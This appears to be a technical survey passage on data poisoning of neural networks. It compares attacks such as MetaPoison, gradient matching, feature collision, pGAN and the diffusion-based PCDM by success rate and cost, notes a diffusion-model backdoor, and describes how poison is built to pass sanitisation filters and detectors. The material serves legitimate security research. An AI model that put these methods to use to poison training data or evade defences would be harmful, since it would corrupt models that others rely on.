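$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, \theta_1)$$

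and then changes the poison in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$.

Two steps recover only about 10% of the inverse Hessian, even in the sharply curved direction above. Huang and colleagues still stopped at two, partly because theoretical work suggested that the first few steps contribute most of the gradient, and partly because numerical errors grow with every step. Another reason was that a gradient computed through one long run overfits to that run's random numbers, which will differ from the victim's.

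Poison computed with a single surrogate also suited only that network at that moment in its training, and failed to steer a freshly initialised one. To make the poison work at any stage of training and from any starting point, they used 24 surrogates, each trained for one epoch more than the last, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them at each of 60 updates to the poison. Between updates, every surrogate trained for another epoch on clean data, and any that reached the end of training started again from new random parameters.

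The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and could also shift the colours slightly. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images) were poisoned, 40–90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The victim networks were trained from scratch, meaning from random parameters, and earlier clean-label attacks had not managed to poison deep networks trained this way. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its model and training procedure. Poisoning 0.5% of the images there succeeded just over 15% of the time.

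Because MetaPoison keeps the outer problem, the attacker can change the attack's goal by changing the loss. In one experiment, every victim model misclassified a picture of a bird after training on data that included altered pictures of other birds, at a poison budget of 10%.

Making 500 poisoned images took the equivalent of about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The unrolled steps include both clean and poisoned data, so the computation required grows with the whole training set. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 GPU-days.

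### Placing poison next to the target

An attacker who knows part of the victim's network can do without the training run. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the final layer picks a label from them. In the *feature collision* attack of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker chooses a target image $t$ and a base image $b$ from the class they want $t$ to end up in. They then look for an image that resembles $b$ but has the features of $t$:

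$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. Each iteration takes a gradient step that moves the poison's features closer to the target's, then pulls its pixels back towards the base image. If the base image shows a frog, a person checking the data will label the poison as a frog.

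This suits a victim who freezes the feature layers and trains only the final one. The final layer is linear, so with two classes it scores an image by $w \cdot f(x)$ for some weights $w$, plus a constant, and

$$\lvert w \cdot f(p) - w \cdot f(t) \rvert \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert f(p) - f(t) \rVert$$

If the features nearly coincide, the poison and the target get nearly the same score, unless the weights are very large. Training puts the poison on the side of the boundary that matches its label, and the target ends up on that side too. The attacker needs to know $f$ but not the training data.

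Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang. One poisoned image per target flipped all 1,099 targets, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's single-image attack. The task favoured the attack because the final layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

When the victim trains all the layers, $f$ changes too, and the inequality no longer gives useful information about the features the attacker computed. Shafahi and colleagues observed this with a single poisoned frog and a target aeroplane from CIFAR-10. Before retraining, the two images' features overlapped. During retraining, the early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the target's stayed among those of other aeroplanes. One poisoned image had turned the boundary by 23 degrees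 on average in the frozen network, but here the boundary barely moved. The poison exploits an error in the early layers, and training on it with its correct label fixes that error.

To keep the poisoned images close to the target in feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity. They used 50 poisoned images made from different bases, and the victim classified about 60% of target birds as dogs. The victim still started from a trained network and trained for only ten more epochs. Huang and colleagues found that feature collision failed at every budget they tried when the victim was trained from scratch. MetaPoison also outperformed feature collision when the victim started from a trained network, reaching 100% success with about 25 poisoned images. Those images were not close to the target in feature space.

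Later versions of the attack surround the target's features with those of poisoned images instead of trying to match them. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) describes the *convex polytope* attack, in which the target's features are a weighted average of the features of several poisoned images. If a linear final layer puts all those images on one side of its boundary, it must put their weighted average there too. No single image needs to match the target, so there is more room for error when the victim's features differ from the surrogate's. The attack is meant for victims whose networks the attacker has never seen. *Bullseye polytope*, a 2020 successor, puts the target at the centre of the surrounding images.

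Finding the weights and the images together is slow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that, on a recent graphics processor, one attack takes 40 seconds with feature collision, 100 seconds with bullseye polytope and more than an hour with convex polytope. All three methods depend on the features changing little after the attacker computes the poison.

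### Matching gradients

The baseline for a targeted attack, the target image with the wrong label, works because every training step on it lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$. In *gradient matching*, the attacker gets the same push from correctly labelled images. They alter the images until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Geiping and colleagues minimise

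$$\mathcal{B}(P, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\left\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(p_i, \theta) \right\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \rVert \; \left\lVert \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(p_i, \theta) \right\rVert}$$

where $p_i$ are the poisoned points and $\theta$ is the parameters of one trained surrogate, which stay fixed. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The objective is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

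This is close to MetaPoison with a single unrolled step. For a small step along the training gradient $g$,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), g \rangle$$

so lowering the attacker's loss after one step means raising the dot product. The clean examples add an amount to it that doesn't depend on the poison, so the attacker can leave them out and process only the poisoned images.

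Dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths turns it into a cosine, so the objective doesn't depend on their size. Geiping and colleagues do this because gradient sizes vary widely during training, and poison can't match them all. When they matched size as well as direction, the success rate fell from 91% to 61%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

### Why alignment should work, and where the argument stops

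Suppose the victim takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the full training gradient $g$. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g$ and the attacker's gradient, and let $M$ limit how fast the attacker's gradient can change. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \cos\gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert + \frac{M}{2}\alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

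If the angle is below 90 degrees, the second term lowers the attacker's loss, and for small enough steps it outweighs the third, even if the gradients are only weakly aligned. For example, suppose $M = 1$, the attacker's gradient is (1, 0) and the training gradient is (0.1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is only about 0.1, but a step of 0.1 still lowers the loss by at least 0.0049. With a step of 0.3, the bound no longer guarantees a decrease.

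Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment stays positive from some point in training onwards and the steps are small enough, the victim's training keeps lowering the attacker's loss, and the gradient of that loss tends to zero.

The attacker optimises the alignment at one set of parameters, but the proof requires it at nearly every set the victim's model passes through during training, starting from random values that the attacker doesn't know. Geiping and colleagues call this requirement their strongest assumption. The attacker also aligns only the gradient of the poisoned images, while the proof concerns the gradient of the whole training set, of which the poison may be 1% or less. And a gradient of zero only means that the attacker's loss has levelled off, which could happen before the label flips.

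The evidence that alignment lasts comes from measurements taken throughout the training of a ResNet-18. In the clean network, the alignment between the training gradient and the attacker's goal soon became negative, while in the poisoned one the average alignment stayed positive to the end. This supports the assumption for the networks measured, but doesn't guarantee it for others.

### Making gradient matching work on real training runs

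Most victims randomly crop and flip their images during training, which can make the poison less effective. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 trained without crops and flips, and 32.5% of the time against one trained with them. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while optimising the poison, success rose to 91%. Geiping and colleagues started each attack from eight random sets of small pixel changes, took 250 steps from each, and kept the set with the best alignment. With 50 steps, the success rate was 40%.

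Optimising 500 poisoned images from eight starts of 250 steps each means processing a million images, equal to 20 passes through CIFAR-10. Each pass takes more work than in ordinary training because the attacker has to differentiate the gradient again. The attacker also needs a trained surrogate. The total work is still far less than MetaPoison's, which takes about 8,900 passes.

For ImageNet, the attacker can download a trained surrogate model. Geiping and colleagues made the poison in under four GPU-hours, and 80% of their attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch succeeded with 0.05% of the images poisoned. Their standard ImageNet test used about ten targets with one victim model each, so the 80% is a rough estimate. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Cloud AutoML, using a looser pixel limit of 32, and the resulting model gave the target the attacker's label in one of five runs.

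The attack can work even if the victim collects only some of the poison. When the victim threw away a random half of the data, clean and poisoned alike, all five attacks on ImageNet still worked. The attack gets weaker with more targets. With a 1% poison budget on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% for two and 36% for four.

### What each attack costs

The table gives one or two results for each method. "From scratch" means the victim trained every layer from random parameters. Pixel limits are on a scale of 0 to 255.

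| Attack | Data and victim | Budget | Pixel limit | Success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient (2017) | Three MNIST digits, convolutional network | 10 images in 1,000 | None, labels changed | No significant rise in error | 2,153 hours in a larger test by Lu and colleagues |
| Feature collision (2018) | Dogs and fish, final layer only | 1 image in 1,801 | 2 | 100% | About 40 seconds |
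| Feature collision (2018) | CIFAR-10, all layers of a trained network | 50 images (0.1%) | None, target blended in at 30% | About 60% | 12,000 passes through the network per image |
| Convex polytope (2019) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 1% | 8 | 0% | Over 1 hour |
| Bullseye polytope (2020) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 1% | 16 | 3.75% | About 100 seconds |
| MetaPoison (2020) | CIFAR-10, several networks from scratch | 1% | 8, plus slight recolouring | 40–90% | About 6 GPU-hours |
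| Gradient matching (2020) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 1% | 16 | 90% | Equal to about 20 passes through the data, plus a surrogate |
| Gradient matching (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-18 from scratch | 0.05% | 8 | 80% | Under 4 GPU-hours |

The rows come from different experiments. Xu and colleagues measured the times in seconds and the "over 1 hour" on newer hardware and CIFAR-10. The polytope attacks look worse here than they are because they were designed for fine-tuning. The depth of the network also matters. Geiping and colleagues put the objectives of feature collision and bullseye polytope into their own attack. On a six-layer network trained from scratch, with a pixel limit of 32, the success rates were 53% and 79%. On ResNet-18, with a limit of 16, both were below 4%.

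### Results from 2025 and 2026

These attacks are at least six years old, but gradient matching still seems to be the standard targeted clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues used it for the main experiments in a paper they revised in September 2026. They took 100 aeroplanes from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with a 1% poisoning budget and eight ResNet-18 victims per attack. The average success rate over the 900 attacks was 79%.

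Success varied widely around the average. About 59% of the attacks worked on all eight victims, while 17% worked on fewer than 40% of them. Xu and colleagues could tell many of the hard targets from the easy ones without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was classified correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the networks classified correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent. An image whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training presumably lies near a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to get it misclassified.

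When the targets were dogs, a 1% poison budget worked on almost all the images. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26% for the consistent images and 66% for the others. The method for telling these two groups apart was unreliable on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each.

Other researchers have had less success with the attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% over 100 tests on CIFAR-10. Different settings can produce gaps of this size. Against ResNet-18 with a 1% budget, Geiping and colleagues got 90% with a pixel limit of 16, but only 45% with a limit of 8 on a standard set of test cases.

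For indiscriminate poison, Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through an entire training run, as in MAGIC. With a 2.5% budget, they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. The method also needs smoother training than usual, so the 14-point drop is weaker evidence of how much the attack would harm victims who use standard training recipes.

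## Can a trained generator replace the optimisation?

MetaPoison and gradient matching optimise the poisoned points directly, so an attacker who wants more points has to run more optimisation. A *generator* is a model that outputs poisoned points. The attacker trains it once and can then produce each new point in a fraction of a second. If training the generator takes ten hours and optimising one point directly takes ten minutes, the generator saves time when the attacker needs more than 60 points.

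Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as an unlimited supply of poisoned samples. The attacker benefits only if the generated points do about as much damage as optimised ones and still work when the victim's model differs from the attacker's surrogate.

### Rewarding an autoencoder for damage

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, considered a network that keeps training on new data after release, such as a speech recogniser on a phone. The attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and feeds it one image with a wrong label. The network takes a training step on that image, and the attacker measures how much the network's loss on a group of normal images has risen.

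They compared two ways of finding a damaging image. In the *direct gradient* method, the attacker measures each pixel's effect on the group's loss separately, using one training step per pixel instead of a full retraining. The attacker then shifts the whole image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats the process.

In the generative method, the poisoned image comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The target network trains on the autoencoder's output, and the attacker measures the loss on the normal images. The change in that loss since the previous attempt serves as a reward. The attacker updates the autoencoder using this reward combined with the gradient of the loss with respect to the normal images. That gradient is a rough substitute for the right one, because it describes the effect of changing the normal images,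 and the attacker can change only the poisoned one. But each round needs one update of the target network instead of one per pixel.

The table gives the time to make one poisoned point and the target network's lowest accuracy after poisoning. Without poison, its accuracy was 96.82% on MNIST and 71.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Normal images in the group | Generator | Direct gradient | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
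| MNIST | 1,000 | 3.9 s, 16.6% | 346 s, 8.8% | 89× |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.4 s, 17.0% | 36 s, 9.6% | 10.6× |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.8 s, 16.4% | 4.2 s, 9.7% | 1.09× |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 14.4 s, 20.7% | 3,448 s, 20.5% | 239× |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.7 s, 20.9% | 581 s, 20.9% | 50× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.6 s, 23.4% | 260 s, 20.8% | 21× |

The speed-up of up to 239 times reported in the abstract is the best of these six results. The direct method slows down as the group of normal images grows, because it runs the whole group through the network again for every pixel. But a bigger group hardly improved its poison. With 10 images instead of 1,000, the method left the CIFAR-10 network at 20.8% accuracy instead of 20.5% and finished in a thirteenth of the time. An attacker in a hurry would choose the small group, and the generator would then be about 20 times faster on CIFAR-10 and barely faster on MNIST.

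Even the 20-fold figure partly reflects a slow baseline. Yang and colleagues measured the gradient pixel by pixel because they thought the mixed derivative was too difficult to compute by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network. Back-gradient optimisation, published the same year, computes it with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. A baseline using that method would replace 3,072 measurements per step with one backward pass, which would probably remove most of the generator's lead.

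The generator also did less harm on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to about 17%, compared with about 9% for the direct method. Both drops are far larger than a single image could cause in ordinary training, because here the network updates on the poisoned image without any clean data. Even an unoptimised image with a wrong label lowered accuracy to about 70% in this setting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken the attack.

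In this method, the attacker runs the loop again for each poisoned point, updating the autoencoder along the way, so the autoencoder speeds up the optimisation without replacing it.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a detector. It records the target network's loss on each incoming example and counts a warning when the loss exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, it checks the network's accuracy on validation data and either raises an alarm or resets the count. This takes little extra computation, because training calculates the losses anyway. On MNIST, every poisoned image had a clearly higher loss than any normal one. They didn't test the detector on CIFAR-10 or against an attacker who tries to keep the loss low. Later work proved that poisoned data need not have a high loss.

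### Trading damage against detection

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a generator that, once trained, produces new poison without further optimisation. The method, pGAN, extends the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a *discriminator* learns to tell those images from genuine ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for them to pass as genuine.

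pGAN adds a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim and trains on a mixture of genuine and generated images. If $G$ is the generator, $R$ the discriminator and $C$ the classifier, the objective is

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{R,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,U(R,G) + (1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)$$

Here $U$ is the usual GAN score, which is high when the discriminator separates the two kinds of image well. The other term is

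$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell_C(G(z))\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_C(x)\big]\Big)$$

where $\ell_C$ is the classifier's loss on one image, $z$ the random input to the generator, $x$ a genuine image and $\lambda$ the share of poison in the mixture. The classifier pushes $W$ up by fitting its training data. The generator pushes $W$ down by producing images that the classifier gets wrong, and pushes $U$ down by producing images that look genuine.

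The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between damage and detectability. At $\alpha = 1$, pGAN is an ordinary GAN and its images are harmless imitations, while at $\alpha = 0$ nothing stops the generator from producing obvious outliers. Muñoz-González and colleagues showed this on two overlapping clouds of points. As they lowered $\alpha$ from 1, the poison moved from the middle of the cloud whose label it carried towards the area where the clouds overlap. At 0.2, most of the poison was still close enough to genuine points to pass as genuine. At 0, it landed far from both the overlap and the genuine points.

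In the main tests, the defender had 500 trusted images per class and discarded any training image that was unusually far from its nearest neighbours among them. The threshold was set to keep 95% of genuine images. For every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, this filter discarded a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones, because the generator avoided the unusual shapes that some genuine images have. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the generator produced high-top sneakers and low ankle boots, all labelled as ankle boots, and a person checking the labels would struggle to judge many of them.

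The damage was modest for the amount of poison. On the digits 3 and 5, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the error rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when 40% of the training images were poison. It rose less on Fashion-MNIST. With 20% poison, the gap in error between the clean and poisoned classifiers shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. pGAN worked better for the narrower goal of getting 3s misclassified as 5s. The researchers trained it on 3s and 5s only, then used its images to poison a ten-digit classifier with a training set of 10,000 images. With 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error barely changed.

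The generator is also awkward to train when $\lambda$ is small. The poison then hardly affects the classifier, so the generator gets most of its feedback from the discriminator and learns to make realistic images that do little harm. An attacker who plans to inject only a few poisoned images must therefore train the generator as if there were many.

It is unclear whether pGAN does more damage than simple label flipping. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected ordinary label flips to do more damage when there is no filter, so they compared pGAN with a stealthier version of label flipping that relabels only images near the other class. With the filter in place, pGAN did more damage than this version. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), however, states that pGAN lowers accuracy less than plain label flipping. When Lu and colleagues ran pGAN on the full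 MNIST dataset with a 3% budget and no filter, it did more damage than label flipping, though the losses were small. It lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for label flips, and that of logistic regression by 2.52 points, compared with 1.52.

Later attacks also used three networks but changed their roles. DeepPoison has a generator and two discriminators. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, one discriminator controls how strongly the generator alters the images, and the other imitates the target model to test whether the poison works.

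### Leader and follower

pGAN's generator earns its reward from the classifier's loss on the poisoned images, whereas an attacker wants a high loss on clean ones. The attack by Lu and colleagues trains a generator on the attacker's real goal. They treat poisoning as a *Stackelberg game*, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it. This is the bilevel problem under another name, but it makes the order of moves explicit. When Lu and colleagues reversed the order, the accuracy lost by the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.47 points.

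The generator takes clean images with their labels and outputs altered images with the same labels. If $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters, the poison $P$ depends on $\phi$, so the attacker can extend the implicit gradient by one more factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial \phi}$$

The first factor is the implicit gradient, which Lu and colleagues compute with the conjugate gradient method. In each round, the surrogate takes 20 training steps on both clean and poisoned data, and the generator takes one step along this gradient. The surrogate never fully converges, so the formula is approximate. The poison did slightly more damage to the networks tested when the generator took 20 steps for each surrogate step, but this took ten times as much computation.

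One update to $\phi$ changes all the poisoned images at once, so the running time does not grow with the poison budget. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the attack took about three and a half minutes per image, compared with 1.7 hours for back-gradient optimisation. If the budget were ten times larger, the time per image would fall to about 21 seconds. The attack still needs a lot of computing resources, and Lu and colleagues could use it on ResNet-18 only by splitting the data into eight parts and training on each part separately.

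They first trained the generator to reproduce its input images unchanged. Without this step, the poison looked odd and was much weaker, lowering the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.41 points instead of 1.11. The attacker's goal mattered even more. When they trained the generator to maximise the victim's training loss instead of its validation loss, the poison did no damage and the convolutional network became slightly more accurate. A generator can raise the training loss by producing images that are hard to fit, but the victim may still classify clean images well. pGAN trains its generator towards a similar goal and still does some damage, perhaps because its discriminator keeps the poison in areas where genuine classes overlap.

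Poison from one generator can work against other models if the attacker picks the right surrogate. Poison computed against logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points but the convolutional network's by only 0.27. Poison computed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the poison made for it, and a three-layer network's by 1.47, nearly as much as the poison made for that network. An attacker who trains only one generator should therefore train it against the more complex network.

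A threshold on the loss, like the one Yang and colleagues proposed, would not have stopped this attack. When Lu and colleagues discarded the 3% of training points with the highest loss, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 1.10 points for their own attack and from 0.74 to 0.73 for pGAN. Sever, which filters out training examples with outlying gradients, reduced the damage from their attack to 0.98.

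### Altering every training image

A generator is most useful when there is a lot of data to alter. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained one to add faint noise to every image in a training set without changing the labels. They had in mind an organisation that releases data for others to inspect but doesn't want anyone to train a good model on it.

The objective is again bilevel. A classifier trains on the noisy images, and the generator is trained to make that classifier's loss on clean images as high as possible. Alternating updates to the two networks were unstable, so Feng and colleagues separated the updates. They first train a classifier from scratch with the generator fixed, recording the classifier's parameters at each step. Then, from each recorded set of parameters in turn, they take one trial training step on noisy images, measure the resulting loss on clean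 images, and adjust the generator to raise it. They repeat this with a new classifier each round, for 500 rounds. Like MetaPoison, this method accounts for only a step or so of training at a time, but does so at many different stages of training.

On CIFAR-10, where the noise could change each pixel value by up to about 8 out of 255, accuracy on clean test images fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to guessing. On MNIST, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, far worse than guessing, but the noise there could reach about 77 out of 255, which is easy to see. The noise also worked against model types that Feng and colleagues had not used to train the generator, including support vector machines and random forests.

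Feng and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were learning the noise instead of the pictures, so they tested the trained classifiers on only the noise that the generator made for test images. The MNIST classifier predicted the right label 95% of the time and the CIFAR-10 classifier 73% of the time. The generator had given each class its own kind of noise, and the classifiers used it as a shortcut, which fails on clean test images because they have no such noise. The generator was not trained on the test images, which suggests that a data owner could train it once and reuse it on new pictures.

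This kind of damage requires control of nearly all the training data. *Error-minimising noise*, a 2021 method for making data "unlearnable", lowers the training loss on each noisy image so that the classifier has little left to learn from the picture itself. Lu and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with a simplified version of their own attack that alters existing images without a strict limit on the changes. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 as the share of altered images grows.

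| Share of images altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |
| Simplified attack by Lu and colleagues | 94.95% | 93.22% | 92.80% | 91.85% | 85.77% | 16.65% |

With a fifth of the images left clean, the network still gets more than 85% of test images right. The shortcut can't classify the clean images, so the network has to learn what the objects look like. When Lu and colleagues used error-minimising noise as ordinary poison with a 3% budget, accuracy fell by 0.19 points, about the same as with label flips.

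### Noise from a formula

If a shortcut is all it takes, the noise may not need optimising. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues showed this in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022). They computed the noise with a fixed rule that makes each value a weighted sum of values already computed nearby:

$$\delta_t = \beta_1\delta_{t-1} + \beta_2\delta_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_p\delta_{t-p}$$

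Each class has its own set of weights $\beta$, and random starting values make the noise different for each image. A convolutional network can easily detect the pattern, because its filters also compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. The method needs no surrogate model and no access to the rest of the dataset, yet its noise made data unlearnable about as effectively as optimised noise did.

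*Learning to Confuse* therefore used 500 rounds of training to get a result that a short formula could have produced. Optimisation is more useful to attackers who control only a small share of the data. If 97% of the training data are clean, the network learns the real features anyway, and the poison has to interfere with them. When Lu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data, only attacks optimised to damage performance on clean images had much effect on neural networks.

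### Diffusion models

Recent generators use *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images and can therefore turn pure noise into a picture step by step. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to poison *federated learning*, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. The server never receives the data, but it can reject copies that look unusual.

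PCDM adds a random *poisoning vector* to the images both while the diffusion model trains and while it generates. Raising the vector's average value moves the output further from real images, and raising its spread makes the output more varied. The model also removes noise in fewer, larger steps. Training it and generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.07 seconds per image, compared with 1,445 seconds in total for a standard diffusion model. PCDM's training loss measures only how well the model removes noise, so the attacker controls the damage by adjusting the vector instead of optimising against the victim's model.

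The poison therefore takes very little compute to make, but it was not much more damaging than methods that take even less. Sun and colleagues simulated 100 devices and let the attacker control up to 30% of them. At 30%, with the data spread evenly, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 71.7%. Label flipping lowered it to 72.9%, and VagueGAN, an earlier attack that uses a GAN, to 71.9%. The gaps were wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy there fell from 55.7% to 37.3% with PCDM, 39.4% with VagueGAN and 46.7% with label flipping. When the devices held different mixtures of classes and the attacker controlled 30% of them, VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM.

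The stronger argument for PCDM is that it is harder to detect. Models trained on flipped labels stood apart from the honest ones. Models trained on VagueGAN's data were mixed in with the honest ones but were suspiciously similar to each other, because GANs often produce images with too little variety. Models trained on PCDM's data had about the same location and spread as honest models, and were hard for eight detection methods to identify.

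Defences that change how the server combines the models worked better than the paper's claims of evasion suggest. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and 30% malicious devices, PCDM reduced accuracy by 10.7 points under plain averaging and by 2.8 points under LASA, a defence that filters the models layer by layer. LASA itself reduced accuracy by about two points when there was no attack.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) moves the attack one stage earlier, by planting a backdoor in a diffusion model that other people use to make synthetic training images. The model adds a small trigger to part of the image for classes the attacker has chosen, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model once it is in use. Classifiers trained on these images are poisoned even though the attacker never touched their datasets.

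## How is poison made to pass data filters?

pGAN's generator learned to pass one particular filter, and gave up some damage to do so. Filters of this kind are a form of *data sanitisation*, which means removing training points that look anomalous before training. The reasoning is that poison has to differ from clean data in order to change the model, so a defender who discards the most unusual points should discard most of the poison too.

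Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this reasoning against an attacker who knows which filters the defender might use. With a 3% poison budget, their strongest attack raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, it raised the error from 12% to 29%. Both results are for the most protective of the five filters they tried.

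### The five filters

The defender receives the clean and poisoned points mixed together, so they must fit the filter to the mixture. The filter gives every point an anomaly score. The defender discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest.

| Filter | Anomaly score | Why it seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance from the centre of the point's class | Points far from the others have the most weight in the fit |
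| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres | Only this direction matters much for telling the classes apart |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on the whole mixture | Mislabelled or strange points are hard to fit |
| Singular-value | Distance from a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation in the data | Clean data often vary in relatively few directions |
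| Nearest-neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | A genuine point usually has similar points nearby |

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past all five filters. They added a step to the usual implicit-gradient attack to keep each point within the distance and slab limits, but it never raised the error on Enron above 10%. An attack from 2017 also stopped at 10% error, because the loss filter caught its high-loss poison. Label flipping added only two percentage points of error, even though they tested it against the distance filter alone and let the attacker flip examples from the test set, which should have made the attack easier.

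### Clusters and constraints

The nearest-neighbour filter removes isolated points, so an attacker can defeat it by putting several poisoned points in the same place. Each then has close neighbours, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. Clustering also helps against the singular-value filter, because a cluster can pull the subspace towards itself. It helps against the loss filter too, because fitting a cluster reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single isolated point, so clustered poison tends to end up with a lower loss.

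Clustering does little against the distance and slab filters, since 3% of the data can't move the centre of a class very far. For these filters, the attacker writes the rule into the bilevel problem as a constraint:

$$\max_{P \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; L\big(V, \theta^*(P)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that pass the filter, so any solution passes it by construction.

The line-fitting example shows how little a filter may achieve. Without a filter, the attacker's best choice was $x = 10.5$, which lowered the slope from 1 to −0.048. If a filter admits only points with $x \le 3$, the attacker adds a point at that limit, (3, −1). The slope is then 2/14, or 0.143, which is still much closer to the attacker's goal than to 1.

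A loss filter, which discards the worst-fitting point, would increase the damage here. With the poison at $x = 3$, the fitted line misses the poisoned point by 1.43 and the clean point (2, 2) by 1.71. The filter would discard (2, 2), and the slope would fall to −0.2. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect on larger regression problems, with poison designed to fool ordinary filters. Most of the filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed clean points.

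The set $\mathcal{F}$ also shifts a little with the poison, because the defender fits the filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Koh and colleagues therefore alternated between optimising the poison against a fixed filter and refitting the filter. On Enron, refitting added only a few percentage points of error. It mattered more when the attacker could add 30% poison to a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, where the error rose by 7.5 points with refitting and by 1.1 without it.

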